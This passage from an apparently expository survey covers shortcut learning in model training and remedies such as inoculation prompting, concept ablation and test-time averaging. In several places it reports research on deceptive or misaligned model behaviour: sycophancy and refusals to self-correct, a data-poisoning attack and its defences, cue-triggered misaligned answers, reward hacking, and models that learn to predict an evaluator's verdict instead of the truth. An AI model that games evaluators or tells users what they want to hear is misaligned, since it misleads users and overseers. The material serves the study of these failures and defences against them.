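Over-correction matters most when the model is unsure whether a passage contains code, because a model that is certain can ignore language in every row. Suppose a short Spanish program contains only 0.8 nats of evidence that it is code. With 3,000 counterexamples of each kind, its language contributes −1.1 nats, so the total is −0.3 and the model wrongly answers "prose". An equally ambiguous English program totals +1.9 nats, so the model correctly answers "code".

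The 50% limit applies only when there are two labels. *Looking at Model Debiasing through the Lens of Anomaly Detection* (2024) describes a method that puts four images that conflict with the cue in each training batch for every one that agrees. With two classes, the cue would then point to the opposite label 80% of the time, which reverses the shortcut. But the paper's example images come from Corrupted CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. If the conflicting images are spread evenly over the other nine labels, a cue still goes with its original label 20% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance, so part of the shortcut remains.

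Over-correction can lead a chat assistant to discount what the user says. Ma and colleagues trained models only to stand firm, using data in which an objection always meant that the model was already right. They also tested the models with the same evidence presented either as a reference note or as the user's own opinion. Preference training on algebra problems reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B corrected itself by 18.3 percentage points when the evidence was a note, and by 53.2 points when it came from the user.

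On fact-checking questions, by contrast, both rates fell by about 50 points. The model seems to have become less willing to change its answer on these questions, regardless of the source.

Training only on justified corrections can cause the opposite error. On algebra, it made the same model correct itself 15.0 points more often after a note, but also give in to unsupported challenges 11.7 points more often. After training on both kinds of example, the model still gave in 11.1 points more often than before.

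### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy for a conditional rule is to remove the mark it depends on. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from every prompt, the rate of German answers fell to zero in all nine settings, from above 90% in some of them. But they knew what to delete because they had planted the names themselves. For marks that nobody has identified, they propose standardising templates and other traces of where the data came from, but they haven't tested this.

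One way to do this is to paraphrase all the text, which Mateos Salles and colleagues tried with language models. In one comparison, paraphrasing reduced the success rate of their attack from 50.1% to 18.8%. It removed stray markup well but often kept dates and names, because these look like part of the meaning. When the inserted words survived more than 75% of the time, the attack succeeded in 62.4% to 85.2% of attempts. A team that paraphrases its whole dataset might therefore remove the titles in the example above but keep a place name that appears only in the counterexamples.

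Another option is to leave the mark in place and break its correlation with the behaviour. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues tested this on inoculation prompting in *Don't Inoculate Everything*. During training, a developer adds an instruction that asks for an unwanted behaviour, hoping the model will show the behaviour only when given that instruction. For example, if the training answers are in French but all in capitals, the instruction asks for capitals. But other prompts can still trigger the behaviour.

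The researchers took 250 answers without the unwanted behaviour, repeated them until they filled a quarter of the training set, and paired them with a variety of other prompts. Across five tasks, when prompts didn't request the behaviour, this reduced it to about the level of a model trained only on clean answers. Varied prompts worked better than a single neutral one, even when the model was tested on kinds of prompt left out of training.

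The original instruction still triggered the behaviour. Pairing that instruction with some of the clean answers substantially weakened the link between the instruction and the behaviour, though the link did not weaken steadily in every task. Pairing clean answers with rephrased versions of the instruction reduced the behaviour under other rephrasings, but hardly changed the response to the original wording. For the code classifier, this suggests putting the same kind of title on some of the original Spanish programs and English prose, and leaving some counterexamples untitled. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, with behaviours they had chosen and could separate cleanly.

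A balanced grid addresses over-correction, and researchers have tested it widely. *Let Samples Speak* (2025), for example, samples evenly from the majority and minority groups and trains a new classifier. It reports worst-group accuracy comparable to or better than that of methods that need shortcut labels. Worst-group accuracy is a suitable measure here because it also falls if the model starts failing on examples where the shortcut and the concept agree.

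Equal counts don't make up for a lack of variety. *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (2021) found that a few varied conflict images in each batch worked better than many drawn from a less varied pool. Balancing the four cells also doesn't solve the problem with the titles, because the reversed-language rule fits the data whatever the size of each cell.

A developer can detect a conditional rule by testing on conflict examples from another source, though this doesn't correct it. English programs from a new repository would have no titles, so a classifier that had learned the exception would get them wrong. This test is less useful for behaviour that appears only when a mark is present, because the new source may lack the mark. Dubiński and colleagues found the misaligned answers by adding cues from the training data to ordinary questions. A developer can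 cover both cases by testing each conflict example from a new source with and without the suspected mark.

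## What can be done when counterexamples cannot be obtained?

A developer may lack counterexamples because conflict cases are too rare to collect, because nobody knows the confound exists, or because people can't label the conflict cases correctly.

Rarity is usually the easiest of these obstacles to get around. Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies, has 13,064 male and 8,105 female attorneys in its training data, but only 173 male and 973 female paralegals. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) needed 1,100 biographies per profession with a chosen share of men and women, and there weren't enough male paralegals for some settings. The paper used a language model to change the gender in other biographies and kept their profession labels.

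A confound is harder to deal with when a search for cues has missed it, because the developer doesn't know what to edit. In that case, a substitute for counterexamples helps only if it works without anyone identifying the shortcut.

If people can't label the conflict cases, finding or writing more of them doesn't help at all.

### When labellers share the error

Suppose a team trains a model to judge whether mathematical arguments are correct. The intended concept is correctness, and the shortcut is looking correct to the team's labellers.

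| | Looks correct to the labeller | Looks wrong to the labeller |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Agreeing cell: label "correct" | Conflict cell (concept-only): label "wrong" |
| Wrong | Conflict cell (shortcut-only): label "correct" | Agreeing cell: label "wrong" |

The label follows the shortcut in all four cells, so labels in the conflict cells repeat the labeller's errors and teach the model to make them too. If the team kept only short arguments that it can check with certainty, every label would be right, but the conflict cells would be empty and the shortcut would be perfectly correlated with the intended concept. Someone who could label a conflict example correctly would have noticed the error, so the example would no longer be a conflict example for that person.

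Researchers call this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) restates a distinction that Christiano and colleagues drew in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the model internally represents as true, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answers whenever the judge is right.

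*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a model can learn, every agent that stays capable when conditions change will predict the evaluator's verdict instead of reporting the truth. It also proves that even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may produce an agent that predicts the verdict, provided the training method does not distinguish between agents that do equally well on the training data.

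That last condition matters because training often favours one of two features that fit the data equally well. Truth might be easier for a model to learn than a particular labeller's opinion, but lying was among the weakest of the 37 text features in the ranking experiments, which gives some reason to doubt this.

A partial remedy is to use labellers of different skill. Arguments that fool a novice but not an expert are counterexamples to "looks correct to a novice", and the expert can label them. This does not correct the expert's errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* relies on a related extrapolation. The model is trained with information about how good the evaluator is, over a range of quality, and is then prompted in deployment for the judgement of an ideal evaluator. There are no labels from an ideal evaluator to check the result against.

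Another approach is to replace human labels with labels drawn from the model itself, as *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) does. On a task where models are much better than people, this method reached 80% accuracy, the same as training on correct labels, while human annotators got about 60% right. The method fails when the intended concept is not salient to the model. In one test, the poem that counted as better was always the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better and gave no hint of this rule.

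Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such tests have been too easy, because their datasets often contain no feature more salient to the model than truth. They built datasets that do contain such features, and tried both unsupervised methods and methods that train on easy, checkable cases in the hope that the model will generalize to hard ones. No method performed well reliably, and combining them helped only partly. Removing the human labeller removes one shortcut, but the model may still learn another that is easier for it than truth.

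### Naming the intended feature

The simplest substitute is to tell the model what the labels mean. In the 2026 experiments on feature strength, the normal prompt did not explain the labels X and Y, but the researcher also tried prompts that described the intended feature. For numerical density, the researcher defined X as text full of specific figures and Y as text with almost none, and told the model to ignore "every other property of the text".

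Compared with a neutral prompt of the same shape, naming a feature moved fine-tuned models towards it in the large majority of 1,326 conditions. It usually did so even when the named feature had been losing, which is the case a developer cares about. For a few of the strongest features, such as leetspeak, naming had the opposite effect, perhaps because they had little room to gain. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked well even for lying.

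Naming the feature in the instruction had little effect on probes. The instruction came before the passage, so the model could have taken it into account while reading, but the activations averaged over the passage hardly changed. Naming a feature seems to change which information the model uses for its answer, and a probe on the passage measures activations from before that choice. A better description of lying therefore probably won't improve a probe for lying much.

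This method requires knowing only the intended concept, so it can help against a confound that nobody has noticed. It might even help when labellers share the same error, since a prompt can specify truth rather than what seems true to people. But the training labels would still fit both concepts, and the experiments didn't test this case. Even if the method moves the model towards the intended feature, the shift may be too small to overcome a strong shortcut.

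### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting instead names the unwanted trait in an instruction during training, and the developer later leaves that instruction out. It adds no counterexamples, unlike the "inoculation" of Liu and colleagues.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school maths problems whose answers were always in Spanish and in capitals, so no training example separated the two traits. A model trained on these answers learns both. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered ordinary chat prompts in English, still often in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish in normal case.

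Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a model gives the first Spanish word of an answer a probability of 0.001. Its loss on that word is 6.9, and training changes the model a lot to reduce it. If the instruction raises the probability to 0.95, the loss is only 0.05, which leaves little to learn. In support of this, they taught a model that an assistant called Alice writes in capitals and one called Bob speaks Spanish. Instructions that depended on these associations worked as inoculations only after this training.

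In a second paper of the same name, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, give a formula for the effect:

change in the trait = *k* × (level in the training answers − level the instruction already produces),

where *k* is how fully the training carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose a trait normally scores 10 out of 100 and the training answers score 90. With *k* = 1, ordinary training raises the trait by 80 points, to 90. If an instruction already brings it to 80, training raises it by only 10 points, to 20. In a small test with 32 measurements, *k* was consistently close to 1.

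The formula also predicts that if the instruction brings out the wanted trait along with the unwanted one, the model learns less of both. Asking for brief answers during training removed brevity and kept playfulness. But when the wanted trait was empathy and the unwanted one was playfulness, asking for playful answers suppressed both, because playful answers tend to be empathetic too.

Wichers and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4 using data with a perfect confound, in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always scored 3 or 4 and all others scored 0 to 2. The test data reversed this correlation. Telling the model during training that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment greatly improved its accuracy, and the best instruction closed most of the gap with a model trained on data without the correlation. Instructions that named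 a different cue, such as food or shoe size, did much worse, so the developer has to know the shortcut.

### Where inoculation falls short

An inoculation can discourage a behaviour such as sycophancy, but it doesn't show the model what to do instead. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on maths exchanges in which the user was always right and the assistant always agreed. Telling the model to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct made it less likely to agree with wrong solutions later, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective.

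*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* tested 16 instructions in two positions on a rebuilt version of the task. When the instruction came after the user's message, agreement with false answers fell by 20.9 percentage points on average. But in every condition, less than 0.6% of responses contained a genuine correction, which a counterexample would have included. When the model stopped agreeing, it mostly refused, gave no usable answer, or appeared to disagree while keeping the user's wrong answer or reasoning.

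Another objection is that prompts can still bring out the trait. After Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", it gave misaligned answers under several other system prompts, some of them benign. Part of the apparent benefit may also come merely from the difference between the training and test prompts. *conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* argues that models tie what they learn to any fixed pattern in the training prompts. In its experiments, a change that brought back the wanted trait at test time also brought back more of the unwanted one. The difference in prompts can't explain the whole benefit, because instructions unrelated to the unwanted trait worked much less well in both original papers.

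Later versions of inoculation try to stop the training instruction from triggering the unwanted trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues mix in clean answers under other prompts. Their models showed less of the trait than models trained with plain inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and clearly less in 33. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small set of added weights, which a user can't type. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) uses a new token as the instruction and deletes it before deployment. In one test with reckless sports advice, typing the original English instruction made 32% of a Qwen model's answers misaligned after Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, but only 0.1% after the new-token method. The new token barely reduced sycophancy, however. The same Qwen model affirmed 27.4% of users' wrong answers, compared with 29.8% after training with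 no inoculation.

These improvements use counterexamples, which the method was supposed to do without. Africa and Holmes define their token with about a thousand matched pairs of answers, where one answer in each pair has the unwanted trait and the other doesn't. They also fill half the fine-tuning set with clean answers, drawn from 500 distinct examples, which are counterexamples because they show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. A team that has no counterexamples can use only plain inoculation.

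Africa and Holmes say that Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite work in which inoculation only partially protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

### Removing the unwanted concept during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from 2025, works on the model's activations instead of its prompts. Researchers first look for directions in the activations that stand for recognisable concepts, using only the training data or the fine-tuned model's answers to general chat prompts. They find these directions with principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation, or with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that are each active only occasionally. A person or a language model then reads the texts that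 activate each direction most and decides which concepts are unwanted. During fine-tuning, the model has to work without them. If **v** is an unwanted direction of length 1, each activation **h** becomes

**h** − (**h** · **v**)**v**,

which has no component along **v**. The training examples and labels stay the same.

The researchers tested the ablation method on two multiple-choice tasks whose training data always contained the shortcut. In one, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun, which always matched the gender stereotype of a profession during training. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sport and grammar, and the model had to learn which one to answer. After ordinary fine-tuning, models followed the wrong cue when the correlation was reversed, both on the pronoun task and on most combinations of questions. In some cases,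 ablation raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. Sparse autoencoders worked better than principal components on these tasks.

It failed on one combination, which paired a question about subject-verb agreement with one about pronouns. The researchers struggled to find directions that separated these related ideas. The earlier calculation for probes suggests why related ideas are hard to separate in general. If the activation differences for the concept and the shortcut have a cosine of 0.8, completely removing the shortcut's direction leaves the concept's difference with only 60% of its length.

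Removing only part of the shortcut can also fail, because a probe follows whichever activation difference is longer. If the shortcut's difference has length 3, the concept's has length 2, and the two are at right angles, removing 40% of the shortcut's leaves 1.8 and the probe switches to the concept. If the shortcut's difference is ten times as long as the concept's, removing 90% of it only makes them equal. Ablation therefore has to be most thorough for weak concepts such as lying. A network can also learn to bypass the removed directions, or learn another shortcut that nobody thought to remove.

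An advantage of ablation is that nobody has to suspect the shortcut beforehand, as long as someone recognises it among the directions the analysis finds. That takes a lot of manual reading, and automated reading is currently less reliable. The researchers expect examples of the wanted behaviour to work better than ablation where a developer can get them, at least against emergent misalignment, and offer ablation for cases where that isn't possible.

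### Training a model to focus or ignore

In *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025) train a model to use or disregard a feature on request. Their method, focus instruction tuning, pairs each example with an instruction, such as to focus on how two sentences are related or to ignore their genre. The example has its true label when the instruction is to focus on the task or ignore the shortcut, and the label the shortcut suggests when the instruction is to focus on the shortcut.

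Such an instruction can't work when the confound is perfect, because the true label and the shortcut's label are then the same for every example. The instruction never changes the answer, so the model can learn to ignore it. In their experiment with MultiNLI sentence pairs, Lamb and colleagues made each genre agree with its associated label only a third of the time. Since there are three labels, genre did not help predict the label, and two thirds of the training examples conflicted with the cue.

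The method may still help if a model that has learned from examples to ignore one cue can then ignore another on request. Lamb and colleagues tested this with BBQ, a set of questions in which a social stereotype suggests an answer that the passage may not support. They trained on six kinds of stereotype, such as those about gender, and tested on three others. Three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters followed the instructions about as accurately on the new kinds as on the kinds used in training. On MultiNLI genres missing from the training data, the models were more than 80% accurate when told to ignore the genre or focus on the task.

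A team with many counterexamples for some cues could therefore train on those and name the cue it has no counterexamples for. But social stereotypes are similar to one another, and learning to ignore them may not carry over to a cue such as emotional tone in a lie detector. The models also had trouble on HANS, the word-overlap test, where the cues themselves overlap. Finally, the developer can name the new cue only if they already know what it is.

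### Averaging over altered inputs

The remaining substitute changes the test inputs instead of the trained model. Matton and colleagues use an editor to write one version of each test input for every value the shortcut can take, then average the classifier's answers across the versions. For the code classifier, this would mean scoring each passage in both Spanish and English.

Under their assumptions, the classifier's log-odds for a label are the sum of the evidence from the concept and a fixed amount from the shortcut,

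λ = ln(share of that label's examples with the cue / share of the other label's examples with the cue).

If the cue appears in 95% of one class and 5% of the other, λ is ln 19, so the cue adds 2.9 nats to the log-odds when present and subtracts 2.9 when absent. For a passage with 1 nat of evidence from the concept, the versions with and without the cue get log-odds of 3.9 and −1.9, or probabilities of 0.98 and 0.13. The average probability is 0.55, which gives the right answer but is underconfident, since the concept alone would give 0.73. Matton and colleagues prove that equal weighting always keeps examples in the right order, even though the probabilities are off.

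They tested six open-weight models on two tasks. In one, the model graded maths solutions, and the shortcut cue was the user's stated opinion of the solution. In the other, the model distinguished attorneys from paralegals, and the cue was gender. The cue had a strength of 95% in training, and the test data reversed the correlation. The comparison models were trained on balanced data, in which the cue did not predict the label.

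| Task and training | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, averaged | AUROC, balanced data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, averaged | Accuracy, balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, labels only | 0.077 | 0.676 | 0.791 | 6.4% | 52.1% | 71.5% |
| Occupation, labels only | 0.378 | 0.945 | 0.945 | 38.6% | 86.8% | 86.3% |
| Maths, labels and text | 0.062 | 0.725 | 0.688 | 5.9% | 59.7% | 57.1% |
| Occupation, labels and text | 0.271 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 29.2% | 84.8% | 85.5% |

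Averaging did as well as balanced training on occupations, but much worse on maths with the usual training on labels only, where its accuracy was barely above the 50% expected from guessing. When the models also learned to predict the input text, averaging did slightly better than balanced training on maths. Averaging could then sometimes weight each version by the probability the model assigned to it, and these weights carry some extra information about the label. But balanced training on labels only was still the best option for maths.

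Averaging can only recover what the classifier has learned about the concept. As the confound approaches a perfect correlation with the label, λ grows without limit, and in theory the average approaches 0.5 for every passage. The maths results fit this. With labels-only training, averaging scored an AUROC of 0.796 at a cue strength of 75%, about the same as balanced training, and 0.676 at 95%. The occupation results didn't follow this pattern, as the score rose from 0.886 at 75% to 0.945 at 95%. The study didn't include training on a perfect confound, and the proofs exclude it by assuming that every value of the cue occurs with every label.

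Averaging also requires a known cue and a reliable way to edit it, and anyone who has both can make counterexamples. It is therefore mostly useful to people who can't retrain the model, such as customers of a commercial one, and they have to edit every input and run extra predictions for it.

### How the substitutes compare with counterexamples

| Substitute | What the developer must know | Test on a perfect confound | Comparison with unconfounded training data |
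|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the intended feature | The intended concept | Yes | None |
| Plain inoculation prompting | The unwanted trait or cue | Yes | Recovered most of the lost accuracy on restaurant reviews |
| Concept ablation | How to recognise the unwanted concept in the activations | Yes | None |
| Focus instruction tuning | The cue and the label it suggests | No | None, though it matched dedicated debiasing methods on BBQ |
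| Averaging over altered inputs | The cue and all its values | No | Equal on occupations, mixed on maths |

The two direct comparisons, by Wichers and colleagues and by Matton and colleagues, used training data with no confound left in it. A developer with a real dataset would more likely have to choose between a substitute and a few dozen or a few hundred counterexamples, and neither study made that comparison. They also didn't test the substitutes against each other on the same task.

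When the cue is known, counterexamples are still a strong option. They show the model the right answer, which inoculation can't do, and an editor good enough for averaging can usually write them. Naming the intended feature takes almost no effort and doesn't interfere with counterexamples, so a team fine-tuning a classifier has little reason not to do both. When the confound is unknown, naming the feature is also the obvious first step, and ablation is a more laborious second step.

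All five substitutes need conflict examples for testing. If the examples are rare but people can label them, a few dozen may be enough to show whether the model has stopped following the shortcut. If people can't label them, a model that has learned the truth will get the same score as one that has learned to convince its labellers.
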